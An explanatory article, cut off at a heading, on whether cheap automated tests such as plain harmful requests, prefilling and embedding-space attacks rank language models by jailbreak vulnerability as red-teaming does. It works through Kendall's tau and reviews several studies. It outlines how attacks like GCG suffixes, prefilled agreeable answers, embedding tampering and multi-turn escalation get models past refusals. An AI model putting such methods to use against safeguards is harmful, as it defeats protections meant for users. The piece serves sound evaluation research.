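# Testing cheap AI safety metrics against red-teaming with Kendall's tau

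## What is compared, and how Kendall's tau scores it

Red-teaming a language model means deliberately searching for inputs that make it behave harmfully. People or attack algorithms try to get the model to produce, for example, instructions for a weapon, a usable fake news story or somebody's private data, when its developer trained it to refuse such requests. This work is slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for cheap automated measurements that would rank a set of models by safety in the same order as red-teaming does. Several of these researchers score the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation coefficient that the statistician Maurice Kendall introduced in 1938.

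The proxy metric, or proxy, is the cheap measurement. The criterion is the red-teaming result that the proxy should reproduce. The panel is the set of models on which researchers measure both.

### What red-teaming produces

The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* opens with four experts at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, asking a chatbot for the ingredients of a bioweapon. The chatbot refuses. They then run an algorithm that sends it thousands of automated prompts until it complies. Such a session produces a finding that the developer can use to repair that one system, but it does not yet produce a number that can be ranked.

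Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe how red-teaming moved from findings of this kind towards quantities, especially the attack success rate (ASR). ASR is the share of harmful requests or, in some studies, of attempts, on which an attack obtains a harmful answer. It has become the standard measure, reported in 66 of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *What Counts as Attack Success?*

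The judge is the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as harmful. The simplest judge checks the answer against a list of refusal phrases and counts the attack as successful if none appear. Other judges are classifiers trained to recognise harmful text, language models with a grading prompt, and human readers. In the review by Wan and colleagues, 39 papers used a specified classifier, 35 a language model, 14 phrase matching and 13 human annotators, often in combination.

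The choice of judge can change the ranking that proxies are tested against. The same researchers had eight judges score the same outputs from two Meta models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The attack was GCG, which appends an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. A human annotator found almost no difference between the models, with ASRs of 4.2% and 5.0%. One classifier rated Llama-2 as more vulnerable (4.4% against 1.9%), although the gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. OpenAI's moderation tool rated Llama-3 as more vulnerable (7.7% against 3.5%), largely because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

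### Why it costs so much

Red-teaming has long taken many hours of human work. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming* (2026), twenty people who are themselves targets of stereotyping worked for 45 minutes each, about 15 hours in total, and produced 82 attack attempts, of which 52 succeeded. At that pace, one person would need about 55 hours to make a single attempt at each of 300 harmful requests on one model, and more than a thousand hours to do the same for twenty models. Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, note that the expense of human annotation limits both the number and the variety of test cases.

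Automated red-teaming shifts work from people to computers, but it still takes a lot of computing time. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) ran six attack algorithms against each model, which took an average of 1,731 seconds on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, for every harmful request. For their 300 requests, that is about 144 chip-hours per model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports an automated search for universal jailbreaks, attacks that work across many requests, that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on the older A100 chip, or about 80 years on a single chip. OpenAI also used human experts and external testers.

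Red teams also have to redo at least part of their work for each system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the key advantage of red-teaming over benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, is that a red team can adapt its evaluation to the system being tested. This adaptation also makes the work hard to reuse. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which announces an automated red-teaming model, calls current approaches unscalable and a bottleneck.

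A proxy skips most of this. Of the proxies Beyer and colleagues tried, the one needing the least compute sends the harmful request unmodified and passes a single answer to the judge. This takes about one second per request, or five minutes for all 300. The proxy can be useful even though hardly any modern model complies with such a plain request, because it only has to give information about which models a serious attacker would break more often.

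### Ranking, predicting and certifying

People may want different things from a proxy score. A developer with forty checkpoints of the same model, saved at different points in training, may want to know which five deserve a full red-teaming. The order of the proxy scores is enough for that. An insurer or a customer may want to know the level of risk, such as whether a determined attacker will succeed on 20% or 60% of requests if the model scores 2% on the proxy. A regulator may want a certificate that the rate of harmful answers is below some limit.

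Tau tests only how well a proxy ranks models. It doesn't measure how safe they are, so tau can be high even if every model in the panel is dangerous.

Certification is by far the most demanding of these uses, and even the criterion often falls short of it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives a harm rate above which a benchmark of modest size can certify a category of harm to a stated standard of evidence, and below which no passive benchmark of feasible size can. Suppose a model answers 300 independent harmful requests without one harmful reply. A model that fails once in a hundred requests would do this about 5% of the time, so the clean result is about 20 times as likely from a model that never fails. A model that fails once in ten thousand would do it 97% of the time, so the result is only 1.03 times as likely from a model that never fails, and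 the tester can barely distinguish the two. At that failure rate, a product that receives millions of requests a day would still fail many times a day.

Stronger attacks help, but they also give only a bound. When the research organisation FAR.AI attacked four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, it found no universal jailbreak for the two most resistant, and concluded that an attacker would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one, if one exists. For the least resistant model, the cost was $58. These estimates are useful, but they don't prove that any model is safe. A proxy that ranks models exactly as red-teaming does would have all these limits and add its own.

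Tau ranks models here. A researcher could also compute it over prompts, to see whether the requests that cause failures in one model also cause them in another, or over attacks, to see whether two tests agree on which attack is strongest. A high tau over prompts or attacks is no evidence for a high tau over models. Chouldechova and colleagues treat claims about the relative safety of systems and claims about the relative strength of attacks as separate, and the experiment with eight judges shows why. All eight scored a second attack, which alters the model's internal computation to disable its tendency to refuse, between 58 and 91 percentage points above GCG. Yet two of these judges ranked the models in opposite orders.

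### Counting pairs

Kendall (1938), in *A new measure of rank correlation*, proposed a coefficient for the relationship between two rankings of the same set of objects, and recommended it as easy to calculate and natural to interpret. Both claims hold up. Take any two models in the panel. If the proxy and the criterion put them in the same order, the pair is concordant. If the orders differ, the pair is discordant. With C concordant and D discordant pairs among n models, the definition in Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kendall tau metric* is

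tau = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

The denominator is the number of distinct pairs. Tau is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and on average 0 when they are unrelated. A high score should mean the same thing on both measurements, so a proxy that measures refusals, where a high score is good, needs its sign flipped first.

Consider a panel of six invented models:

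| Model | Red-team ASR | Proxy score | Proxy score, lowest three set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 25% | 2% | 0% |
| C | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| D | 55% | 5% | 5% |
| E | 70% | 9% | 9% |
| F | 90% | 30% | 30% |

Six models make 15 pairs. In the first proxy column, the only discordant pair is B and C, because red-teaming breaks C more often but the proxy ranks B as worse. The other 14 pairs are concordant, so tau = (14 − 1)/15 = 13/15 ≈ 0.87.

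If no two models tie, (1 + tau)/2 is the share of pairs that the proxy orders correctly. Here it is (1 + 0.87)/2 = 0.93, or 14 out of 15 pairs. Any tau in the literature is worth converting this way, because the raw coefficient can sound better or worse than it is. A tau of 0.5 means the proxy gets one pair in four wrong, and a tau of 0 means it does no better than a coin flip.

Real panels contain discordant pairs too. The security company Cisco tested 15 closed models from five developers both with single prompts and with attacks that continue over several turns of a conversation. As Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports the results, Anthropic's Claude models gave way to single prompts only a few percent of the time and to longer attacks 11% to 16% of the time. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high single-prompt ASR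 and yet the lowest multi-turn ASR of all, about 8%. Anyone who used the single-prompt test as a proxy for the longer one would get the order of Nova 2 Lite and every Claude model wrong. (Cisco sells AI security products, so an independent repetition would be welcome.)

Every pair counts equally, so misordering B and C, which are 15 points apart in ASR, lowers tau as much as misordering a pair 60 points apart, although the second mistake would matter far more to a buyer. Chance can also change the count. If the proxy test had 100 requests, the scores of 2% and 1% would differ by a single harmful answer, and one fewer from the higher-scoring model would have produced a tie. Confidence intervals, discussed later, estimate how far such chance differences can move tau in a panel of six.

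Tau also doesn't measure whether the criterion for undesirable behaviour is a good one. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that one could precisely define undesirable behaviour as any answer that contains the word "hibiscus". Some proxy would surely rank models in the same order as that criterion, giving a tau of 1.

### When the proxy cannot tell models apart

The last column of the table sets the three lowest proxy scores to zero, so they tie. This tends to happen when a cheap test is so easy that the safer models all pass it, and it stops distinguishing between them. OpenAI reports that its latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness evaluations. Its system card for GPT-5.6 has a small example of a tie, where three earlier models, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Thinking, all score 1.000 on extremism in a set of challenging prompts.

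The three pairs among A, B and C are now tied on the proxy, so they are neither concordant nor discordant. The remaining 12 pairs are all concordant. The value of tau depends on which version one computes.

Tau-a keeps the original denominator, the number of all pairs. It gives 12/15 = 0.80, lower than before. Tau-b adjusts the denominator for ties:

tau-b = (C − D) / √((N − T)(N − U)),

where N is the number of all pairs, T the number of pairs that tie on the proxy and U the number that tie on the criterion. Here N = 15, T = 3 and U = 0, so tau-b = 12/√(12 × 15) = 12/13.42 = 0.89.

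So the proxy got worse, since it can no longer order the three safest models at all, and tau-b went up from 0.87 to 0.89. The reason lies in what the zeros removed. Before the change, the three pairs among A, B and C contributed two concordant pairs and one discordant pair, a net gain of one. Making them ties lowers the numerator from 13 to 12, which is 8%, but it lowers the denominator from 15 to 13.42, which is 11%. The proxy lost its one mistake along with two correct answers, and tau-b partly excuses it from the pairs on which it has no opinion. (A third formula divides by C + D alone. It gives the same result as tau-a when there are no ties, but here it comes to 12/12, a perfect score.)

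Tau-b's adjustment for ties makes sense when the ties reflect a real equality between models. Suppose the criterion also had A, B and C at exactly the same ASR. Proxy and criterion would then agree completely, but tau-a would still be only 0.80, because three of the 15 pairs are tied and can't count as concordant. Tau-b would be 12/√(12 × 12) = 1, which is surely fairer. But the adjustment inflates the score of a proxy whose ties come from a lack of resolution. In safety testing, those ties occur among the safest models, where a developer choosing between two well-defended models most needs the proxy to work.

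In a more extreme case, the proxy gives zero to every model except F, so it only distinguishes the worst model in the panel from the rest. Tau-a falls to 5/15 = 0.33, but tau-b is still 0.58.

Researchers who report a tau therefore have to state which version they used, and ideally how many pairs tied, because "Kendall's tau" can refer to more than one version. The SciPy function that many Python users call returns tau-b by default. Ties also change how tau converts into a share of correct pairs. With ties, (1 + tau-a)/2 is the share of correct pairs if every pair tied on one or both measurements counts as half right. In the example, that share is 0.90. (1 + tau-b)/2 can't be interpreted this way.

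### Spearman's rho and Pearson's correlation

Studies of proxies usually report two other coefficients alongside tau, and sometimes instead of it. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points on a plot of the criterion against the proxy fit a straight line. Spearman's rho is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks instead of scores. The lowest score gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and tied models share the average of their ranks. The coefficients for the six models are as follows.

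| Coefficient | Original proxy | Lowest three set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Tau-a | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Tau-b | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Pearson's correlation | 0.86 | 0.87 |

Only tau-a registers the loss of the three safest models to any visible degree.

Rho is higher than tau in the first column, although both describe the same single mistake. This is common. Beyer and colleagues report a rho of 0.94 and a tau of 0.83 for the same proxy on the same models. A reader who compared a rho of 0.94 from one study with a tau of 0.83 from another would see a difference in quality where there may be none. A similar gap separates tau from Pearson's correlation. If two quantities follow a joint normal distribution with Pearson correlation r, the expected tau is (2/π) arcsin(r), according to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kendall coefficient of rank correlation*, so an r of 0.9 goes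 with a tau of about 0.71.

Rho penalizes large misplacements more heavily than tau does, because it squares the differences in rank. Suppose the correct order of six models, from safest to least safe, is A to F. One proxy swaps A with B, C with D and E with F. Another moves A from first place to fourth and leaves the rest in order. Each proxy produces three discordant pairs, so tau is 0.60 for both, but rho is 0.83 for the first and 0.66 for the second. Tau suits someone choosing between two shortlisted models, because it is based on how many pairs the proxy orders correctly. Someone more worried about a single gross misplacement has some reason to look at rho as well.

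Tau and rho both depend only on the order of the scores. Any transformation that keeps the order, such as taking logarithms or dividing all scores by ten, leaves them unchanged, while Pearson's correlation is guaranteed to stay the same only if the transformation is also linear. If F's proxy score rose from 30% to 95%, tau and rho would not change, but Pearson's correlation would drop from 0.86 to 0.75.

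A proxy can therefore rank models well but still give poor predictions of their ASR. In the example, the best-fitting straight line is roughly ASR = 31.5 + 2.2 × proxy score. For model A, with a proxy score of 0%, the line predicts an ASR of 31.5%, but the true figure is 12%. For model E, it predicts 51%, but the true figure is 70%. Errors of nearly 20 points are large when ASR across the whole panel runs from 12% to 90%, and they occur despite a Pearson correlation that many readers would call strong. They arise because the proxy squeezes most of the panel into a narrow band, so models with proxy scores between 0% and 9% have ASRs from 12% to 70%. Beyer and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. Unmodified requests succeeded less than 5% of the time except on models that the full set of attacks almost always broke, so a straight line did not fit the points, although the order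 was good.

A curve would fit better than a line, and with enough red-teamed models one could try to estimate it. But the estimate would have to be very precise near zero, where one extra harmful answer on the proxy may correspond to ten or twenty points of ASR. It would also have to hold for the next model, whose developer may have trained it to refuse exactly the plain requests that the proxy contains. Even a proxy score of zero does not show that a model is safe. Model A scores zero, and red-teaming still gets a harmful answer from it on 12% of requests.

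## Three cheap attacks tested against a six-attack ensemble on 33 models

Tim Beyer, Jan Schuchardt, Leo Schwinn and Stephan Günnemann carried out the most direct test yet of substitutes for red-teaming that need less compute. They ran an ensemble of six attacks against 33 models, measured three proxies on the same models, and calculated how closely each proxy reproduced the ensemble's ranking. They released the study as a preprint in February 2025 and published it the same year at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

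### The simulated attacker

The criterion is a simulated attacker rather than a human red team. It combines six attack algorithms that together produce 727 candidate prompts for every harmful request. Such algorithms take a request the model would refuse and search for a rewording, or for surrounding text, that makes the model answer. Two classifiers judge the answers, and an answer counts as harmful only if both flag it. The attacker succeeds on a request if at least one of the 727 prompts gets a harmful answer. A model's attack success rate (ASR) is the share of the 300 requests on which the attacker succeeds.

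Each model is tested on about 218,000 prompts, with 727 attempts at each request, and it fails a request if even one attempt succeeds. This rule suits a worst-case view of security, since a real attacker also needs only one success, but it gives the judges 727 chances per request to make a mistake.

Requiring two classifiers to agree reduces such mistakes, but less so if both misjudge the same answers. Such overlap is a concern because the human audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that leading language-model judges did, on average, no better than chance on the unusual outputs that attacks produce.

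The ensemble is itself a stand-in for the human attackers a developer is worried about. A high tau shows that a proxy ranks the models much as these six algorithms do, but attacks by humans might still produce a different ranking. In Cisco's results, Nova 2 Lite looked weak against single prompts but strong against long conversations, which shows how much a ranking can depend on the type of attack.

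### The three proxies

Direct prompting, the unmodified request judged on a single answer, measures how often a model complies when nobody is trying to trick it.

In a prefilling attack, the tester also writes the first words of the model's answer, in a tone of agreement, and the model continues from there. Language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. An answer that starts helpfully therefore tends to continue helpfully, even when the model would have refused if it had written the first words itself.

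The embedding-space attack changes a model's embeddings, the long lists of numbers into which a language model first converts each token. Prompts can only contain tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so an algorithm that searches for a harmful prompt has to try many combinations. The embedding-space attack instead calculates which small change to the numbers would most increase the probability of a harmful answer, makes that change, and repeats. The resulting numbers usually don't correspond to any text that someone could type, so the attack can't be used through a chat window. But it is fast, and models that are easily made to produce harmful answers this way may also be the ones most vulnerable to real prompts.

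Beyer and colleagues measured how many seconds each method took on an H100 chip. The totals in the last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| Method | Seconds per request | One model, 300 requests | 33 models, 300 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-attack ensemble | 1,731 | 144 hours | 4,760 hours |
| Embedding-space attack | 5 | 25 minutes | 13.8 hours |
| Prefilling | 1 | 5 minutes | 2.8 hours |
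| Direct prompting | 1 | 5 minutes | 2.8 hours |

The paper reports that the attacks reduce compute by three orders of magnitude. That is right for direct prompting and prefilling, but the ensemble uses only about 350 times as much compute as the embedding-space attack. The developer with forty checkpoints would need about 5,770 chip-hours to red-team all of them, but about 725 to prompt all forty directly and then red-team the five most promising.

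The proxies also need different kinds of access. Anyone who can use a model can prompt it directly. Prefilling requires an interface that lets the user write part of the answer. The embedding-space attack requires the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so an outsider can't run it on a closed model.

### Agreement across model families

When Beyer and colleagues compared models from different families, direct prompting reached a tau of 0.83, and the other two proxies reached 0.73 and 0.61. The 0.73 is probably for the embedding-space attack, because they recommend that attack and direct prompting in their abstract, but not prefilling.

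A panel of 33 models has 528 pairs. If all 33 models entered the comparison and none tied, a tau of 0.83 means that direct prompting put about 45 pairs in the wrong order. A tau of 0.73 means about 71 pairs in the wrong order, and 0.61 means about 103. Random guessing would get about 264 wrong, so all three proxies carry information about the ranking. Direct prompting, the simplest and least compute-intensive of the three, seems to carry the most, but confirming that 0.83 is really better than 0.73 would take a paired test.

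Some of this agreement is easy to get, because the panel includes models that the ensemble almost always broke, and direct prompting separates these from the rest. Suppose there were ten such models. Separating them from the other 23 orders 230 of the 528 pairs correctly, so a proxy that did only this and ordered the other pairs at random would reach an average tau of 230/528, or 0.44. To reach 0.83, it would also have to order about 85% of the remaining 298 pairs correctly. So direct prompting probably did much more than pick out the worst models, though how much more depends on how many there were.

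The abstract attributes a Pearson correlation of 0.87 and a Spearman's rho of 0.94 to direct prompting and the embedding-space attack together, which can mislead a quick reader because these are the best results of two different proxies. The rho of 0.94 belongs to direct prompting, whose scores fit a straight line poorly, so the 0.87 must come from the embedding-space attack. Neither test alone provides both the ranking and the linear prediction that these numbers suggest.

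The coefficients also changed between versions. The preprint's abstract gives 0.87 and 0.94, while the workshop version's gives 0.86 and 0.97. Neither abstract explains the difference or gives a confidence interval. A single model changing position between versions could account for a gap as large as the one in rho, from 0.94 to 0.97. If 33 models are in perfect order and one of them moves 13 places, rho falls from 1 to 0.97. The case for direct prompting doesn't depend on which figure is right, but the second decimal may not be meaningful.

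### Why plain requests rank well and predict poorly

An invented example shows how direct prompting can rank models so well even though it hardly ever succeeds on the safer ones. The odds of a harmful answer are its probability divided by the probability of a harmless one. Suppose the ensemble multiplies these odds by 150 for every model.

| Model | ASR with direct prompting | ASR with the ensemble |
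|---|---|---|
| V | 0.1% | 13% |
| W | 0.5% | 43% |
| X | 2% | 75% |
| Y | 5% | 89% |
| Z | 30% | 98% |

The order is the same in both columns, so tau is 1. Pearson's correlation is only 0.66 because most of the models score near zero on the proxy, as in the earlier panel of six. At the high end, Y and Z are 25 points apart on the proxy but 9 on the criterion.

This example assumes that the attacks multiply every model's odds of complying by 150, but real attacks help more against some models than others. That factor could vary by 2.5 times from model to model without reversing any pair, because the starting odds of neighbouring models differ by a factor of at least 2.5, and those of V and Z by more than 400. In general, direct prompting ranks models well when they differ more in how readily they comply with a plain request than in how much an attack adds.

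A developer can break this condition unintentionally. Suppose the developer of Y trains it further on plain harmful requests until its direct ASR falls from 5% to 0.1%, but the training doesn't make it more resistant to attacks. Y now ties with V as the safest model on the proxy, while the ensemble still succeeds on 89% of requests. This turns two concordant pairs (Y with W, and Y with X) into discordant ones and a third (Y with V) into a tie, so tau-a drops from 1 to 0.5.

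The embedding-space attack fits a straight line better, presumably because it is strong enough to succeed at rates closer to the ensemble's. But it is less useful at the top of the scale, because an attack that breaks several models on nearly every request can't be used to rank them, just as direct prompting can't be used to rank models that refuse everything. Another weakness of prefilling is that developers can train models to resist it specifically. One publicly available variant of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, was trained to refuse even after a harmful reply has begun. Such training should lower a model's prefilling score more than it lowers its vulnerability to other attacks.

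### How many requests direct prompting needs

Beyer and colleagues found that direct prompting needs at least 50 requests to rank models well. It needs this many because it rarely succeeds. If a model gives harmful answers to a share p of plain requests, and the requests are independent draws, the probability of seeing no harmful answer in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a model whose true direct ASR is 0.5%, this probability is 78% with 50 requests and 22% with 300.

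| True direct ASR | Zero successes in 50 | Zero successes in 100 | Zero successes in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 61% | 22% |
| 1% | 61% | 37% | 5% |
| 2% | 36% | 13% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 8% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |

Very different models can therefore both score zero on 50 requests. In the invented example, W and X have direct-prompting ASRs of 0.5% and 2%, but ensemble ASRs of 43% and 75%. With 50 requests, direct prompting ranks them correctly only 55% of the time, ties them 36% of the time, and reverses them 9% of the time. With 300 requests, it ranks them correctly 94% of the time.

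The scores are also coarse. On 50 requests, a model that scores below 5% can only score 0%, 2% or 4%. On 300 requests, there are 15 possible scores below 5%, so a panel with more than 15 models in that range must contain ties. These ties affect how to interpret the 0.83, because tau-b only partly penalizes a proxy for pairs it leaves tied.

Fifty is thus a minimum for a panel like this one, which includes some weak models. A panel of well-defended models would need far more. If a model complies with one plain request in 2,000, a tester needs about 6,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer. Running them would take only about 100 minutes, but it would be harder to find 6,000 harmful requests that aren't near-copies of one another.

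The judge would also have to be extremely accurate. If it mistook one refusal in 200 for compliance, a model that never complied would score 0.5%, ten times the true rate of the model that complies once in 2,000. The proxy would then mostly rank models by how often the judge misclassifies their refusals. A month after the proxy study, three of its four authors published *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025), which argues more broadly that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable judging can make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly.

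One could also ask the same requests many times, since a model's answer usually varies between attempts. But a model that never complies with a harmful request in 100 attempts may still do so at least once in 100,000. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests ways to predict which requests will have this result with Qwen 3 4B, a small open model. A method that extrapolates along a path between two models predicted this as well as plain repetition did, while using up to 30 times fewer attempts.

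That result concerns telling requests apart within one model, and it doesn't show whether the same estimates would rank different models in the same order as red-teaming. If they did, they would help with the models on which direct prompting is weakest.

### Variants of one model and checkpoints of one training run

A ranking across families compares models that differ in many ways, including their developer, their training data and how much effort anyone put into making them refuse. A developer choosing between versions of one model faces a narrower problem, and the versions may differ less. Beyer and colleagues looked separately at versions within two families, Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 3 8B, which they chose because their popularity has led to many versions.

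Each family includes the ordinary instruction-following model as a baseline, along with modified versions. Some have had additional safety training, some have had adversarial training, in which the model learns to refuse while under attack, and some use a defence called circuit breakers. Others were modified to improve general performance, which can weaken refusals. The published plots show the success rate for each variant. Their captions contain no claim about correlation, so the 0.83 from the cross-family comparison shouldn't be assumed to hold when choosing between variants of a single model.

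Circuit breakers train a model to produce incoherent text when it encounters unsafe content, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* warns that such outputs may make judges even less reliable. The ranking of the variants with this defence may therefore depend on how the classifiers treat incoherent text. Because the proxy and the criterion use the same requests and the same way of judging, the same classifier error can make a model look unsafe in both and raise tau.

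For the third comparison, Beyer and colleagues followed Llama 3 8B Instruct through continuous adversarial training, which makes the model robust by attacking its embeddings during training. They report that all three proxies were highly correlated with the simulated attacker. They say limited time and resources kept the comparison to four checkpoints.

Four checkpoints can be ordered in only 24 ways, so a random ranking is perfect about 4% of the time. A more serious problem is that the checkpoints come one after another in the same training run. If the ensemble's ASR fell steadily during training, any other measure that fell steadily would match its order exactly. So would a ranking by number of training steps, which involves no safety test. A proxy would be useful if it flagged a problem in a training run, such as robustness peaking halfway and then declining, before anyone had paid for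 red-teaming.

Scoring this training run with an embedding-space attack is also somewhat circular, because the model was trained against attacks of that type. Its score on the proxy might therefore improve faster than its resistance to real prompts. The high correlation shows that the two moved in the same direction here, but it doesn't show that they moved at the same rate.

### Which models were in the panel

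The size of the panel is not entirely clear. Beyer and colleagues report 33 models in the text, but their appendix lists 24 named models and 12 training checkpoints, which makes 36. Counting only the four checkpoints in the published comparison gives 28. The number of models affects how much evidence supports the headline figure. If only the 24 named models entered the cross-family ranking, there would be 276 pairs instead of 528, and a tau of 0.83 would mean about 23 misordered pairs.

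Many of the models also derive from Llama-3-8B. These variants share most of their training, so they are likely to share weaknesses too. The panel therefore provides less evidence about models in general than 33 unrelated models would.

All of the models are small. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B have about seven and eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), which was already modest in 2025. Using small models made the study affordable, especially the ensemble. But the leading closed models have had much more safety training, and their developers add defences such as filters that block harmful requests before they reach the model or harmful answers before they reach the user. Direct prompting would give such a product a score close to zero, whatever the strength of the underlying model.

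### An independent test of the embedding-space attack

Nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison on larger or newer models. The nearest independent evidence covers only one of the three proxies. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attacks that alter a model's internals can predict the success of attacks that only alter the prompt. The attacks tested included an embedding-space attack based on earlier work by Schwinn, who co-wrote the proxy study.

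Their main panel contains 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from which they had tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge (unlearning). They used eight unlearning methods and kept eight checkpoints of each, then added one public model. They attacked every version with five prompt-based attacks and six that tamper with the model, and recorded how far each attack raised the model's score on a multiple-choice test of that knowledge. This criterion differs from the proxy study's because it measures whether knowledge comes back and doesn't involve refusals or a judge.

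The embedding-space attack's success correlated positively with that of the best prompt-based attack on each model. Che and colleagues used Pearson's correlation, giving more weight to models where unlearning worked best, so their figures can't be compared with a tau. They also rightly declined to treat their very small p-values as a formal test, since 65 versions of one base model are not independent. The same caution applies to the proxy study's many Llama variants.

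The relationship weakened when the UK's AI Security Institute supplied a private attack and its own set of biology questions. Only deleting a portion of the model's weights and training the model briefly on harmless text still clearly predicted the result. The embedding-space attack was no longer very useful. Part of the decline may come from the new questions, because Che and colleagues conclude that tampering can be informative about new attacks without being informative about new tasks.

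They then turned to jailbreaking, which is closer to what Beyer's group studied. They tested nine variants of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, eight tuned for refusal or safety and one tuned to comply with everything. They found no clear correlation between tampering attacks and the best prompt-based attack, but acknowledge that they could easily have missed a real relationship with only nine models. Tampering did correlate well with Cascade, a private attack from the company Haize Labs that works over several turns of conversation. That result comes from the same nine models, so it is no more reliable than the negative one.

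Correlations between attacks on the 65 unlearned models may explain why direct prompting outranked the embedding-space attack in the proxy study. The prompt-based attacks, including a short fixed text written by hand without any automated search, correlated strongly with one another (0.78 to 0.97). The tampering attacks generally had weaker correlations, both with the prompt-based attacks and with one another. A crude prompt-based test may therefore have more in common with a compute-intensive prompt-based attack than a sophisticated test of the model's internals does.

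Tampering may be better suited to estimating a model's worst-case behavior. Che and colleagues compared the best prompt-based attack on each model with the stronger of two kinds of fine-tuning attack, which briefly retrain the model on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 unlearned models, and on 60 of 65 when compared with the institute's private attack. It therefore gives a cautious upper estimate of what a prompt could achieve, and takes no more than a few dozen training steps. It doesn't give a ranking, because a fine-tuning attack that succeeds on almost every model does little to show which is safer.

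The embedding-space attack also saved less compute here. Developing it took 1,200 passes through the model, compared with about 5,000 to 26,000 for GCG, which appends an optimised string of characters. But another prompt-based attack needed only 630. The factor of 350 in the proxy study comes from comparing one quick attack with six algorithms run afresh on every request. An evaluator whose criterion took less compute would save correspondingly less.

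## Predicting attack success from a few prompts on 79 models

Direct prompting ranked the 33 models tested well, with a tau of 0.83, but a developer wants to know how far to trust such a score for a new model that nobody has attacked yet. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) tested this in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* by holding back some models' attack success rates, predicting them from a handful of prompts, and comparing the predictions with the true rates.

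### The criterion is a large fixed test

Helm and colleagues collected 82 models from 24 providers, ranging from the very small Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They dropped three from the prediction experiment because too many requests had failed, which left 79. The prompts come from MultiBreak, a collection of attacks that build up over several turns of conversation. They sent only the last turn of each attack, so every model received the same 2,622 prompts. A model's attack success rate (ASR) is the share of these prompts on which the judge finds no refusal.

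No person or algorithm adapts these prompts to the model under test, so the criterion is much weaker than red-teaming. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that the last turn alone may not capture an attack that escalates gradually. That could affect the models' ranking as well as their measured attack success, as it did in Cisco's tests.

The criterion is also cheap to measure. The study's experiments with defences took about 1.5 million requests and cost about $1,000. At that average price, running all 2,622 prompts would cost just under $2 per model, though more for the most expensive models. Using 50 prompts instead would cut the cost by 98%, but the cost is already small.

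The main judge searches each answer for 30 refusal phrases and also counts answers shorter than ten characters as refusals. It gives a mean attack success rate of 51%, compared with 23% from a language-model judge on a subset of the prompts, but the two judges rank the models similarly.

The true ASR also covers all 2,622 prompts, including 254 harmless controls. A model that refused every harmful prompt and helpfully answered every harmless one would score 9.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.000 because it returned mostly content-filter blocks, presumably on the harmless prompts too. The criterion therefore ranks a model that blocks everything as safer than one that refuses only the harmful prompts.

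### From a few answers to a predicted ASR

The method relies on models that have already taken the full test. The tester sends the new model a few of the 2,622 prompts, chosen at random, and looks up how the known models answered the same ones. A separate embedding model turns each answer into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that similar texts get similar vectors. The distance between two models over m prompts is then

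D = √((1/m) Σ ‖xⱼ − yⱼ‖²),

where xⱼ and yⱼ are the two models' vectors for prompt j. Two models that answer every prompt in nearly the same way have a distance close to zero.

Multidimensional scaling, a standard technique, places the models as points in a space, here with eight dimensions, so that the distances between points match these distances as closely as possible. The tester then predicts the new model's ASR from the known ASRs of nearby models. Helm and colleagues used the five nearest neighbours when they first checked that the space carried information about safety. If those five had ASRs of 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 40%, a simple average would predict 30%.

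No judge grades the new model's answers. Harmless prompts predicted ASR about as well as the median category of harmful ones. Helm and colleagues conclude that the space captures a model's general behaviour, and suggest that testers may not need to send harmful prompts at all. But an answer's style may also indicate who built the model, in which case its neighbours are just other models from the same developer.

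The study's "Ensemble" is a weighted average of the neighbours' prediction and the new model's ASR on the few prompts it received. Cross-validation on the training models sets the weights. With one prompt, the observed ASR gets 17% of the weight on average, and with 50 prompts it gets 84%. Suppose the neighbours predict 30%. If the new model complies with its single prompt, the Ensemble predicts 0.17 × 100% + 0.83 × 30% ≈ 42%. If it complies with 20 out of 50, the Ensemble predicts 0.84 × 40% + 0.16 × 30% ≈ 38%, which is close to the observed 40%.

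### Three simpler predictions

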